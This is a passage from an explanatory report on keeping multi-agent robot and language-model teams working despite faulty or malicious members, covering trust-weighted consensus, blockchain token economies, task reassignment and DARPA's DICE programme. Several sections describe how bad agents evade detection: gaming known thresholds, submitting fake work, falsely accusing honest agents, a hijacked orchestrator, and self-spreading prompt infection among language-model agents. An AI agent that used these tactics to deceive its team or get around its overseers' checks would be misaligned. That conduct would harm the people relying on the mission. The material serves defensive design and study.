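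## How can a collective find and isolate a bad agent?

A filter such as W-MSR limits the harm a bad agent can do in each round, but it never identifies that agent. It also keeps discarding unusual reports from honest agents. If the team can work out which agent is bad, it can ignore that agent and make better use of the others' observations.

### Four grounds for suspicion

The easiest evidence to gather is a contradiction between agents' reports. A drone that reports an empty roof where two others see a family is probably wrong. As with the lying scout in Anthropic's experiment, this test works only where several agents have looked at the same thing.

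A collective can also find a bad agent by comparing its reports with a model of how a healthy agent behaves. Suppose a drone reports that it is flying straight ahead at 10 metres per second, but its reported position moves only 200 metres in a minute instead of 600. Either the speed or the position is wrong, and the collective can detect this without another agent's report.

A collective can also look for agents that agree too closely. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) treated three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, because honest robots that see different parts of a floor rarely calculate the same number. But honest estimates also converge as a swarm settles on an answer, so the rule removed some honest robots.

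Radio signals provide physical evidence about the sender. A signal reaches the receiver directly and by reflection from walls or hillsides, in a pattern that depends on the transmitter's position. If messages from seven identities all arrive with the same pattern, one machine may be sending them. This test doesn't depend on the content of the messages, so a Sybil attacker can't pass it by telling plausible lies. But two honest drones flying close together may produce similar patterns, and a captured drone that uses its own radio under its own name will pass the test.

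The fourth ground for judging an agent is its past reliability. This helps only if the team eventually learns which reports were right, and it doesn't help with a newcomer, which has no record.

### Why half of the isolated agents may be innocent

Suppose 5 of 100 agents are bad, and a test catches 90% of bad agents but also flags 5% of good ones. On average, the team isolates 4.5 bad agents and 4.75 good ones. More than half of the isolated agents are good, even though the test classifies about 95% of all agents correctly.

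This is because good agents are much more common than bad ones. If 50 of the 100 agents were bad, the same test would isolate an average of 45 bad agents and only 2.5 good ones.

Isolation may still be worthwhile, because it reduces the share of bad agents among those that remain from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 180. But the agents isolated by mistake may include a relay or the only drone that has seen a survivor, and others have to take over their work.

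If the team isolates an agent the first time it fails, repeating the test isolates more good agents. If the errors are independent, about 40% of the good agents, or 38, will fail at least one of ten tests. If an agent must instead fail two independent tests, the team isolates on average about 4 bad agents and 0.24 good ones. The second test has to rely on different evidence, though. For example, a drone that contradicts its neighbours because a ridge blocks their view will contradict them again ten minutes later.

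The response can also match the strength of the evidence. After one failed test, the team could send another drone to check the roof. After several, it could stop using the suspect's reports but still let the suspect relay messages. It could revoke the suspect's key, the most drastic step, only when the evidence is strong.

### Trust-weighted consensus, step by step

Ballotta and colleagues developed a method that accumulates evidence about each neighbour while the robots are already working towards agreement. In each round, robot i does the following:

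1. It gives each message from neighbour j a trust value α between 0 and 1, using physical evidence such as the radio signal. A value above ½ suggests an honest sender, and a value below ½ a malicious one.
2. It adds up the evidence so far: β_ij(t) = Σ (α_ij(s) − ½), summed over all rounds s from 0 to t.
3. It ignores every neighbour with a negative total and averages the values of the rest with its own.
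4. It combines this average with its own starting value:

x_i(t+1) = λ_t x_i(0) + (1 − λ_t) × average.

If a neighbour's first three trust values are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, its totals are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The robot ignores the neighbour in the first round and includes it afterwards, so one low value does not permanently exclude a neighbour.

The weight λ_t starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, which protects the robot early on, when its judgements are least reliable. Suppose a robot starts at 10, an honest neighbour reports 12, and the robot wrongly trusts a liar that reports 100. The average of the three values is 40.7. With λ_t = 0.9 the robot moves only to 13.1, but without the extra term it would move to 40.7.

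The chance of misjudging a neighbour after round t is at most

e^(−2E²(t+1)),

where E is the distance between the neighbour's average trust value and ½. In the simulations, malicious vehicles had an average trust value of about 0.43, so E was about 0.07. The bound then takes about 450 messages to fall below 1%. It is a cautious bound, and a normal approximation suggests that about 95 messages would be enough. If the average were 0.1, even the cautious bound would require only 15.

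In the simulation, two platoons of five cars had to merge at a common speed while three malicious vehicles kept sending a constant value. When λ fell slowly rather than quickly, the honest cars took longer to agree but ended closer to the speed they would have chosen without the attack. Ballotta and colleagues prove bounds that point to the same trade-off.

They also compared their method with an earlier one in which robots collect evidence for a fixed period before they start averaging. The earlier method did much worse when this period ended a few steps before the cars had classified everyone correctly, and an operator would not know the right waiting time in advance. With λ_t = e^(−0.05t), which halves about every 14 steps, the new method had a much smaller error without becoming much slower.

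More messages do not help if the trust values are wrong on average, for example because reflections off a cliff always make an honest drone's signal look false. The proofs also require that the honest robots can reach agreement through their own links and that the network doesn't change, which may not hold for moving drones. The simulation drew its trust values from probability distributions instead of radio measurements, so it tests how robots should use trust values but not how accurate real ones are.

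### Paying to report

A collective has to record its agents' past reliability, and a record on one central machine would be an obvious target. Some robot swarms therefore use a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of. Robots add entries in blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry without invalidating all the later blocks. A smart contract is a program that every robot runs on this record, so robots with the same record calculate the same result.

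In 2023, Strobel and colleagues used this to set up a token economy in the experiment where 24 physical robots estimated how much of a floor was white. A robot had to pay tokens to submit an estimate. The smart contract rewarded robots whose estimates it accepted and gave nothing to those whose estimates were too far from the swarm's. Robots that sent false estimates therefore ran out of tokens and could no longer report. Every robot also received free tokens at increasingly long intervals, so that all could take part at first.

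In simulation, the method handled liars that reported random numbers about as well as liars that always reported 0%. Strobel and colleagues also simulated swarms of up to 120 robots and missions of up to 600 minutes. But the swarm's membership was fixed from the start, and the design did not guarantee safety against a coordinated group.

Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm Oracle*, added a rule with such a guarantee. Their 12 small robots had to identify which of three coloured landmarks was marked as valuable and agree on its colour. To submit a report, a robot deposited a fixed share of its tokens and voted on whether the landmark was valuable. The smart contract grouped similar reports and waited until a group held two thirds of the deposits the whole swarm could make. The side with more than half of the deposited tokens then won. Its members got their deposits back, plus the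 losers' deposits and some newly issued tokens.

The threshold has to be two thirds. If it were higher, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent. If it were lower, attackers with less than a third could outvote the honest robots in the first reports to arrive.

Issuing new tokens penalises robots that never vote. In the main setting, each agreement created new tokens equal to a third of the original supply. If four of the 12 robots stay silent, their share of the tokens drops from 33% to 25% after one agreement and 20% after two. When Pacheco and colleagues issued no new tokens, silent attackers lost nothing.

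The physical trials used one to four attackers, which voted for the wrong landmarks, refused to vote, did both, or blocked other robots' cameras. Each combination was tested ten times. With one or two attackers, the swarm took less than 50% longer to agree than it did without an attack. With three or four, it took far longer, partly because the camera-blocking robots could form a wall in front of the right landmark. In these trials, the swarm never accepted a false report.

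In 400 longer simulations, all with four attackers, the average time per agreement fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes as the attackers lost tokens, and the average number of reports per agreement fell from 22 to 13. But these averages exclude five runs in which the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens.

The system does not expel robots. Pacheco and colleagues considered it unwise to block suspected robots because fault detection produces false alarms. A robot with a dirty camera loses influence but can regain it once the camera is clean.

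### Can 12 robots tolerate four bad ones?

Pacheco and colleagues write that a group of 12 robots can tolerate four faulty members and a group of 48 can tolerate 16. The classical bound, n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of robots and f the number of faulty ones, allows only three and 15. The paper's own guarantee also requires faulty robots to hold less than a third of the tokens, but four robots out of 12 start with exactly a third.

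The difference comes from the possibility of a tie. If four of the 12 robots are bad, they may all stay silent, so a swarm that has to keep making decisions cannot wait for more than eight reports. But the four silent robots may instead be honest but slow, in which case four of the eight reports that arrived may be false. Neither side would then win, because a decision requires more than half of the deposited tokens. If one honest robot also made a mistake, the false side would win five to three. With three attackers, at least five of the eight reports would be true.

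The method the robots used to agree on new blocks can tolerate almost half of the robots being bad if they are perfectly synchronised, but only up to about a third if they are not. Signatures do not remove the lower limit, because it comes from delays and not from forged messages.

The bound covers the worst possible behaviour, so the successful trials with four attackers don't contradict it. None of the four attack types involved sending conflicting versions of the record to different robots. A group of twelve robots is guaranteed to tolerate three attackers, and will often survive four if the honest robots make few mistakes.

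### Letting newcomers in

A long mission may need new robots, and some of them may be bad. Zakir and colleagues let newcomers report immediately, but let them vote on removing other robots only after contributing a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten.

A removal vote started only if at least half of the swarm, and no fewer than five robots, asked for one. Each eligible robot then submitted a list of suspects. The contract removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists and had at least five votes against it. The other robots then ignored the removed robot.

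In the hardest test, 12 honest robots faced only bad newcomers. Two arrived at each of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more arrived for each robot the swarm removed. The share of bad robots in the swarm peaked at up to 80% when newcomers had to provide ten estimates, and 100% when they had to provide one.

With the longer probation, the share of bad robots fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more were joining. The swarm could recover from a bad majority because most of that majority had no vote yet. With the shorter probation, bad robots quickly voted out honest ones. These expulsions could also stop the blockchain, because only the original robots could add blocks to it.

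Zakir and colleagues ran each setting ten times in simulation and once with physical robots. The physical runs followed a similar pattern to the simulations. The longer probation usually reduced wrongful removals but did not eliminate them. In a test where half of the newcomers were honest, the swarm still removed many honest robots.

### Patient attackers and colluding accusers

An attacker can pass a probation period of ten estimates by submitting ten honest ones. Zakir and colleagues suggest judging robots on their full history so that a few recent reports don't mislead the swarm, but their experiments used only recent estimates and did not test delayed betrayal. A full history can also protect a traitor. A drone that sends 100 true reports and then ten false ones still has an accuracy of 91%, although its accuracy over the last ten reports is 0%. Forgetting old reports more quickly would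 expose the drone sooner, but would also let a known liar recover its reputation sooner.

Reputation systems can increase a patient attacker's power when honest agents are unlucky. Suppose 20 drones start with equal numbers of tokens. Six are secretly bad and hold 30% of the tokens, which is within the limit. A ridge then cuts off five honest drones. If the other 15 share new tokens equally at Swarm Oracle's rate, the six bad drones, without lying, will hold 34% after two agreements.

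Some attackers can earn reputation without doing any work. Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, simulated 15 robots that trained a shared model to predict one another's movements. The system ranked each robot's contribution by its distance from the latest shared model and gave the most tokens to contributions at a typical distance. One type of attacker collected no data. It added random changes, about as large as the previous update, to the latest shared model and submitted the result as its own work. A ranking based on distance cannot directly detect that the robot did no training.

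In Swarm Oracle, a robot could similarly copy the reports of its most reputable peers. Encrypting votes until all are in would make this harder, but Pacheco and colleagues only propose it.

Attackers can also exploit a publicly known threshold. The 2023 token economy accepted estimates within 10 percentage points of the swarm's average, so Zakir and colleagues programmed some attackers to report estimates 9 points below that average. These attackers could keep pulling the average down while passing every check. Robots could counter this by keeping their detection methods private, although all the honest robots in these experiments used the same one.

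Bad agents can also accuse good ones. In Zakir and colleagues' study, the attackers deliberately accused the robots whose estimates were closest to the average. Requiring half of the lists to name a suspect offers some protection, but the contract counts only the lists that arrive. Suppose six of 20 drones are bad and a jammer cuts off eight of the 14 honest ones during a vote. The contract then receives six honest lists and six false ones, so the attackers can remove any drone they choose.

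### When the majority is wrong

These systems treat agreement as evidence of honesty, so they can punish the wrong agents when most of the team shares an error. Zakir and colleagues showed this with the 2023 filter. They started with a simulated swarm of eight robots, four of which always reported 0% white tiles, then added only honest robots. The liars had already pulled the average towards zero, so the filter rejected the newcomers as outliers when they reported values close to the true 25%, and adding more of them did not help.

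A shared fault can do the same even if no drone lies. Suppose a spoofer shifts the position readings of 12 of 20 drones by 200 metres, and the swarm uses Swarm Oracle's rules to agree on where a survivor is. If the first 14 reports come from nine misled drones and five correct ones, the false position wins. The five correct drones lose their deposits, and the misled drones' share of the tokens rises from 60% to about 76%, which makes the next vote even harder for the correct drones to win.

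The same could happen to a team of language-model agents if most of them used one model and misread the same road report. An agent using a different model might read it correctly and lose its influence as a result.

To avoid this, the team has to check some reports against something other than its own opinion, such as a known landmark or a supply drone's record of whether it found anyone on the roof. If the contract paid out tokens only after such a check, it would reward drones for being right instead of for agreeing. However, the team would take longer to identify a liar, and many reports would never be checked.

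## How does a collective reorganise after losses?

Isolating a bad drone stops its false reports, but the team also loses the drone's camera, radio and share of the work, just as it would if the drone crashed. The remaining drones have to take over that work, often before anyone knows why the drone went silent.

### Four meanings of resilience

Resilience engineering studies how systems keep working when events surprise their designers. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (2015), David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, distinguishes four meanings of "resilience".

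| Sense | What the system does | In the flooded valley |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returns to its earlier performance after a disruption | A drone crashes and the search slows until a spare arrives from the base |
| Robustness | Keeps working through disruptions that its designers expected | Two drones cover every sector, so one crash leaves no sector unsearched |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretches beyond its normal limits to meet a surprise | A dam bursts and doubles the flooded area, so the supply drones start searching with their landing cameras |
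| Sustained adaptability | Keeps its ability to adapt as conditions change over time | After five flood seasons, with new vehicles and new tasks, the team can still reorganise |

Improving one kind of resilience can make another worse. Eisenberg's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power lines. Composite poles survive more storms than wooden ones, but they cost more and make it harder to restore the line afterwards.

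*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes brittleness, the opposite of graceful extensibility, as a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past its limits. Most methods for reorganising a drone team deal with losses the designers expected, so they mainly provide robustness and rebound. Extensibility is harder to test because the test has to include a problem the designers did not prepare for.

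### Auctioning a lost drone's tasks

If a team already divides its work by auction, it can auction a lost drone's tasks again:

1. The other drones notice that a drone has gone silent and wait for a set time, in case the link is only poor.
2. They return its unfinished tasks to the list of open tasks.
3. Each drone with the right equipment calculates a bid.
4. Neighbours exchange bids, and all but the highest bidder give up the task.
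5. The winner adds the task to its route.

In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, the value of a task to a robot is 1/(d + ε), where d is the distance to the task and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A drone 200 metres from a roof would therefore outbid one 500 metres away. To send fewer messages, the robots negotiate mainly after significant events, such as a failed action or the discovery of an urgent task. A robot also tries to solve its own problems before it involves the others.

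*Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021) describes an early test of an auction system, MURDOCH, on real robots. Two robots pushed a box towards a goal they could not see, while a third tracked the box and guided them. When one pusher failed, the other carried on alone. Once the failed robot was working again, it rejoined the team and they finished the job together.

An auction can reassign only the tasks that the team has a record of. If a drone spots a family on a roof and crashes before reporting them, the other drones can't auction the rescue because they have no record of the family.

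### Covering the valley with fewer drones

A team that has divided the valley into sectors can redraw the boundaries after a loss. One common rule assigns every point on the map to the nearest remaining drone, so the lost drone's neighbours absorb its sector. If four of 20 drones crash, the average sector and the time needed to search it both grow by 25%.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) presents another method, which has no sectors to redraw after losses. An operator draws the important areas on a map, and each robot plans its path so that the time the whole team spends in each area matches that area's importance. The robots share an estimate of where the team has already been.

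Suppose the operator gives a village three quarters of the importance and the surrounding fields one quarter. In ten minutes, 20 drones would spend about 150 drone-minutes over the village and 50 over the fields. If only 12 drones remained, they would spend about 90 and 30. Both areas would get less attention, but the drones would keep searching both without a new command.

Meyer and colleagues tested the system with up to 50 simulated robots and with a smaller team of ground rovers outdoors. They report that performance declines gradually as the team shrinks. The shared estimate may still include the time a lost drone spent over an area. If the drone's findings never reached the others, the area would wrongly appear to have been searched.

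*A Global Games-Inspired Approach to Multi-Robot Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Teams* (2025) simulated a much heavier loss. The robots had to split their time between delivering cargo and harvesting energy, and half of them disappeared partway through. The rest redistributed themselves between the two jobs, delivered all 20 pieces of cargo and still collected more energy than they used. However, whenever a robot disappeared while carrying cargo, the simulation returned the cargo to the depot. A drone that crashed in the flood would probably lose its package, so the team might run out of supplies even if the remaining drones reorganised perfectly.

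### Moving relays to close a gap

Suppose five relay drones connect the base to a search team 6 kilometres away. They hover 1 kilometre apart, and their radios reach 1.2 kilometres. The middle relay crashes, leaving a 2-kilometre gap.

The four remaining relays can close the gap left by the middle relay by spreading out evenly, 1.2 kilometres apart. None has to move more than 400 metres, which takes 40 seconds at 10 metres per second. But the relays on either side of the gap cannot coordinate the repair, because the link between them is broken. Each relay therefore needs a rule, set before take-off, for where to move if the middle one goes silent. Following the rule does no harm if the middle relay is still working, since every link in the line stays within range.

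The repaired line is less reliable. If a link delivers 90% of messages at 1 kilometre and reception worsens with distance as in Lott and Honary's model, each link now delivers about 83%. The chance that a message crosses the whole line at the first attempt falls from 53% to 40%, even though the line has one fewer link.

If a second relay crashed, the other three would have to hover 1.5 kilometres apart, which is out of range. A search drone would have to become a relay, or the search team would have to move closer to the base.

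Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Attacks*, trained simulated relay drones to choose their positions while a jammer interfered. The network carried about 50% more data than it did with simpler positioning rules, and the drones almost never collided. This supports moving relays in response to trouble, but it is only indirect evidence about repair because the study tested jamming rather than the loss of a relay.

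### Handing roles to other vehicles

When a specialised vehicle fails, another type may be able to do its job, though less well. *MATE-BT* (Lee, Gi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated fire with six robots: one rescue vehicle, three firefighting vehicles and two aerial robots that searched for victims. The rescue vehicle could carry two victims at a time, and each firefighting vehicle could carry one.

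One robot led the team by deciding which jobs the current phase of the mission required. Every robot sent a signal five times a second, and the others treated it as lost after 2.5 seconds of silence. All the ground vehicles carried the leader's software and each had a fixed rank, so if the leader went silent, the next in rank took over.

In one scenario, a firefighting vehicle failed while escorting the rescue vehicle, and another took its place. The rescue vehicle, which was also the leader, failed later. One of the two remaining firefighting vehicles became leader, and both began carrying victims.

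The team completed all ten runs of each of two breakdown scenarios. Missions took an average of 253 seconds without failures, and 324 and 367 seconds in the two breakdown scenarios, increases of 28% and 45%. A new leader took over after about 2.4 seconds, nearly all of which was the waiting time. A shorter wait would speed up recovery, but it would also make the robots more likely to replace a working leader whose signals had briefly failed to arrive.

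If the team splits, each group may choose its own leader. When the groups regain contact, they settle on one leader. This leader goes through the mission plan from the start and checks each phase against the current situation, so it can skip work that either group has finished.

Lee and colleagues also report that four real ground vehicles continued their mission after losing either the leader or another member. An outside system supplied the target locations, so the physical test did not cover the loss of the searchers. The method also assumes that the mission plan stays valid. It can assign a planned job to a new robot, but if the dam bursts, a person has to write a new plan.

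### What variety adds and what it puts at risk

Mixed teams are less vulnerable to common-mode failures. Joshi and colleagues give an example from DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots exploring underground. Dust in the tunnels degraded the robots' cameras but left their laser sensors largely unaffected, so teams with both could keep working. When one team lost flying scouts, its walking robots partly made up for the loss. Ground vehicles can also recharge drones, so flat batteries don't end the mission.

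Losing one specialist can remove a whole capability. In Lee and colleagues' simulated team, only the two aerial robots could search for victims. If both had failed, the four ground vehicles could have rescued the people already found but could not have searched for more.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish differences in hardware from differences in behaviour. If drones have identical hardware but different roles, a software change can turn any of them into a relay. However, they also share the same physical weaknesses.

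To compare teams, Joshi and colleagues define a resilience index:

R = average of J_f / J_nom over all failure modes f,

where J_nom is the team's normal performance and J_f is its performance after failure f. They count a mixed team as more resilient if its index is higher than that of a uniform team.

The index can rank the worse team higher. Suppose a uniform team normally finds 60 people an hour, and 48 after either of two possible failures. Its index is 0.8. A mixed team that normally finds 100, and 70 after either failure, has an index of 0.7, although it finds more people in every case. The index also gives rare and common failures the same weight.

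The review reports a 40% higher mission success rate under jamming for drones that had learned to coordinate, citing Lv, Xiao and colleagues (2023), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based UAV Swarm Communications Against Jamming*. That study is about how drones choose relays and transmission power, and the performance measures in its abstract are energy use and bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that arrive wrong. The abstract doesn't mention a 40% gain, mission success rates or a comparison between mixed and uniform teams. Fewer errors could help a mission succeed, but the 40% figure is not sound evidence that variety protects a team from jamming.

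### Which team recovered better?

A team's recovery also depends on how far its performance falls and how long it stays down. Suppose two teams normally perform at 100, and both suffer losses at the start of a 20-minute period.

- Team A drops to 60, climbs steadily to 90 over ten minutes and stays there.
- Team B drops to 40, climbs steadily to 100 over five minutes and stays there.

One way to score them is to divide average performance over the whole period by normal performance. Team A averages 75 during its climb, and team B averages 70:

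score of A = (10 × 75 + 10 × 90) / (20 × 100) = 0.825,

score of B = (5 × 70 + 15 × 100) / (20 × 100) = 0.925.

Team B has the better score, but it fails if the mission needs performance of at least 50 throughout, for example to keep a rescue helicopter supplied with landing information. Team B spends the first 50 seconds below that level, while team A never falls below 60.

The result also depends on the length of the period, with team A scoring higher over any period shorter than about 4.4 minutes. DARPA's programme instead measures the time to regain the original level, which team B does in five minutes and team A never does. An operator therefore needs to know the lowest level the mission can tolerate, and for how long, before choosing a score.

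### Checkpoints, rollback and replacement agents

Unlike drones, a team of language-model agents can recover by returning to an earlier state. The team saves its files, messages and task list at regular checkpoints. If an agent fails, the team restores the last good checkpoint and continues from there, a process called rollback.

Suppose a task needs n correct steps in a row, and each step has a probability p of an error that sends the team back to the start. The expected number of steps is then

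[(1 − p)^(−n) − 1] / p.

Suppose a task takes 100 correct steps, each step has a 1% chance of error, and any error sends the team back to the start. The team then needs 173 steps on average. If it saves a checkpoint after every ten correct steps, the average falls to 106, because an error undoes fewer than ten correct steps.

This assumes that the team notices every error immediately. If an error goes unnoticed for 30 steps, the last three checkpoints contain it, and the team has to go back to an older one. An agent that is slowly drifting from its role may leave no clearly good checkpoint.

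Rollback also cannot undo events in the outside world. If the booking agent sends a lorry to the wrong town, restoring its files does not bring the lorry back. It may also erase the agent's record of the booking, which could lead the agent to send a second lorry. The other agents may still have messages about the first booking, so the team has to restore all the affected agents to the same point or correct their records.

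Agents should therefore get approval before taking steps that they cannot reverse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that the software around a model can include approval checkpoints, which limit what an agent can do on its own. Unlike saved checkpoints, which help a system recover from a harmful action, approval checkpoints are meant to prevent one.

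Replacing a failed agent is easy in principle, because the team can start another copy of the model in seconds. Deciding what the new copy should inherit is harder. It may repeat finished work if it doesn't have its predecessor's notes, but the notes may also pass on the same problem, as in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where harmful ideas survived in agents' files after the agents had lost their context. A safer handover would include only facts that the team can check, such as confirmed bookings. If the first agent failed because of a weakness in its model, the replacement also needs to use a different model.

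Operators can practise these repairs before they need them. According to Woods, some organisations that run large digital services accept small failures even during important periods, because each one is a chance to learn how to respond. The relief team's operators could stop the booking agent at a random step and compare a rollback with a fresh replacement. They would need to count duplicate bookings as well as completed deliveries, since a team can finish its task and still waste half its lorries.

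### How many failures can a person handle?

People can often fix problems that a team has no procedure for, but their time is limited. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested whether it matters which operator handles which robot failure by comparing random assignment with ARFA, a method that adapts the assignment.

| | Random assignment | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
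| Average duration of failures | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Average time to complete the task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Team success in resolving a failure within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

The Sudokus were the operators' main task, so helping the robots more effectively did not distract them further. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and a simple rule such as choosing whoever is free might have closed part of the gap.

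Better assignment does not remove the limit on human attention. If each failure occupied one person for 258 seconds, that person could handle at most 14 an hour. Any more would have to wait, and the waiting robots could cause further failures. Woods calls this condition saturation, in which the system has used up its capacity to respond and even a small new problem can cause a collapse. Reid and colleagues list a similar risk for language-model agents, whose activity can overwhelm human oversight before anyone has time to intervene.

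Meyer and colleagues' map also reduces the operator's workload because the operator gives one instruction to the whole team, and the same instruction works for 50 robots or ten. This leaves more time for decisions the robots cannot make, such as whether to abandon the fields and concentrate on the village.

### The price of spare capacity

All these methods need someone with time to take over the lost work. If N drones are each busy for a share u of their available time, the team can lose k of them without dropping any work only if

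k ≤ N(1 − u).

A team of 20 drones can absorb four losses if the drones are busy 80% of the time, but only one if they are busy 95% of the time. To get this protection, the operator has to leave some of the team's flying time unused on a normal day.

Losses beyond that limit can lead to further losses. The remaining drones fly more, so their batteries run down sooner and more of them have to return to base, which leaves even more work for the rest. Woods calls this pattern decompensation. He also warns that managers under pressure to produce more may cut the reserves that prevent it, because the need for them is easy to overlook while the system is working well.

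*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) used simulations to measure the trade-off in keeping such reserves. Three search robots and three debris-clearing robots had three valuable searches and seven ordinary clearing jobs to complete, each with a deadline. A search robot could unexpectedly find its way blocked and need help. Across 40 random environments, methods that arranged backup in advance met more of the search deadlines but finished fewer of the clearing jobs than methods that planned less for trouble.

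AURA, the method with the smallest overall loss, sent a support robot to work on debris near the search where possible, so that it would be close by if the search robot needed it. In the valley, a spare drone could search the fields beside the relay line and break off as soon as a relay stopped transmitting.

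## Is a collective safer without a central coordinator?

A coordinator that knows where every spare drone is can quickly send one to fill a gap. But if the whole team depends on that coordinator, losing it does more damage than losing any other member. DARPA wants to remove this dependence through DICE (Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence), a research programme for collectives of up to 100,000 agents. However, experiments on language-model teams suggest that a central agent can also catch mistakes before they reach the final result.

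### DARPA's case against the orchestrator

In the June 2026 call for proposals for DICE, the programme that Jha manages, DARPA argues that an orchestrator is a bottleneck. It has to read reports from all the agents and send them orders, so its capacity limits the size of the team. If the orchestrator is a language model, a long mission can also produce more text than it can process at once. If each message is 200 tokens long, or about 150 words, the messages from one mission would total a million tokens in DICE's first phase and 200 million in its last. The amount of computation grows faster than the text, because a standard model compares every token with every other. Ten times as much text takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

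An orchestrator can also slow the response to new events. If a drone sees a bridge collapse, it could warn the nearest lorry directly. Under central control, the drone first has to report the collapse to the orchestrator, which then changes the plan and sends new orders.

DARPA's third objection is that the orchestrator is a "catastrophic single point of failure". If it crashes, nothing assigns tasks. If an attacker takes it over, every agent receives the attacker's orders from the source it normally obeys.

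These arguments are strongest against a single orchestrator that handles everything. A hierarchy of orchestrators could divide the reading among many models, although the one at the top would remain a target. Jha's briefing cites a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, probably *Prompt Infection*, to support the claim that one compromised agent can infect a whole team. But a self-copying message can also pass between peers, so removing the orchestrator would not stop it.

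DARPA itself expects central orchestration to work better for some missions with well-defined workflows.

### A local adaptor on each agent

DICE would attach software called a local adaptor to every agent. One part of the adaptor would coordinate with neighbouring agents by exchanging bids and information with them and tracking their reputations, so that the team could isolate the bad ones. The other part would detect when its own agent was drifting from its role and correct it.

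The two parts depend on each other. If the control part can keep an agent in its role for only 1,000 steps, the coordination part should not give it a task that takes 3,000 steps without a check along the way.

The call for Jha's programme suggests one way to keep an agent in its role when the developers have access to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They run the same question and answer with and without the role assignment, and take the difference:

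role vector = activations with the role − activations without it.

During the mission, the adaptor adds a multiple w of this vector to the activations:

new activations = current activations + w × role vector.

A larger w holds the agent more firmly to its role, but could make it too rigid. For example, the relief team's booking agent should keep arranging transport but still be able to suggest a boat when the road floods. The adaptor can't access the activations of closed models, so it would have to work through the agent's memory, its tools and the text it receives. It could also try to influence the agent with incentives.

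If 100,000 agents run the same adaptor, an error in it could cause a common-mode failure, affecting all of them even though no single machine gives the orders. DARPA encourages bidders to examine attacks on the control mechanism but does not require them to.

### From 500 agents to 100,000

DICE has three phases, with the following targets.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
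| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages per mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Failed or compromised agents | 20%, benign | 20%, Byzantine | 33%, type not specified |
| Messages needed to recover, with N agents | Order of N² | Order of N log N | Order of N |

The call confirms the numbers of agents and messages. The failure percentages come from Jha's briefing, which labels all the targets "notional". Section 2.5 of the call, on metrics, describes the same progression from benign to Byzantine failures but does not repeat the percentages. It also notes that in some cases a team may be unable to recover its full performance. The 33% target is just below the theoretical limit of one third for agreement without signatures.

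DICE's targets work out to ten messages per agent in every phase, so it aims for much larger collectives but not for more communication by each agent.

The recovery targets are less precise than they look, because "order of" allows any constant multiplier. With 500 agents, N² is 250,000, 50 times the number of messages in the entire mission. Actual recovery could take far fewer messages, but the target doesn't guarantee that. In Phase 3, N is 100,000, a tenth of the mission's messages.

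The final phase will also include agents that create other agents. This could make it harder to limit the share of bad agents, because one bad agent might create more bad agents.

### What DICE will and will not test

DICE will take place entirely in simulation. DARPA told bidders that it would not fund tests on physical platforms, and the programme's web page, *DICE*, also excludes developing or deploying autonomous systems in the real world. The programme covers unreliable or missing communications but does not focus on attacks on the network itself.

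The evaluators will create compromised and rogue agents by telling them to behave that way, so the tests can measure how well a team copes with a bad agent, but not how easily an attacker could create one.

DICE will compare its teams with a centrally orchestrated one only in Phase 1. A separate evaluation team will build the central system and may keep improving it until the comparison in month 8. DARPA says this phase will focus mainly on benign conditions. In the later phases, DICE teams will compete only with one another, so they won't be compared with a central team once attacks become the main focus.

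The choice of missions could also favour decentralised teams. The call for Jha's programme asks evaluators to explain why their missions suit decentralised AI. A win for the DICE teams would then show only that they are better at such missions.

Jha's programme has no results yet. Its grants listing closed on 25 August 2026 and moved to the archive on 24 September, and no award seems to have become public by early October. DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 1 February 2027, which would put the comparison with a central team in September 2027.

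### Six teams with one faulty member

There is already some evidence on how team structure affects the damage a faulty agent can do. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures:

- In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next.
- In a flat team, the agents exchange messages as equals.
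- In a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent oversees others that also communicate with each other.

The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to program, solve arithmetic puzzles, translate and judge texts. Huang and colleagues made one agent in each team faulty without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages.

Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear teams. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the higher-level agent, which saw several versions of an answer and could recover from one agent's mistake.

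However, the faulty agent was never the one that produced the final result. For example, in a debate system called MAD, a debater was faulty but the judge was not. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a fault-free overseer but didn't test how much harm a compromised one could do.

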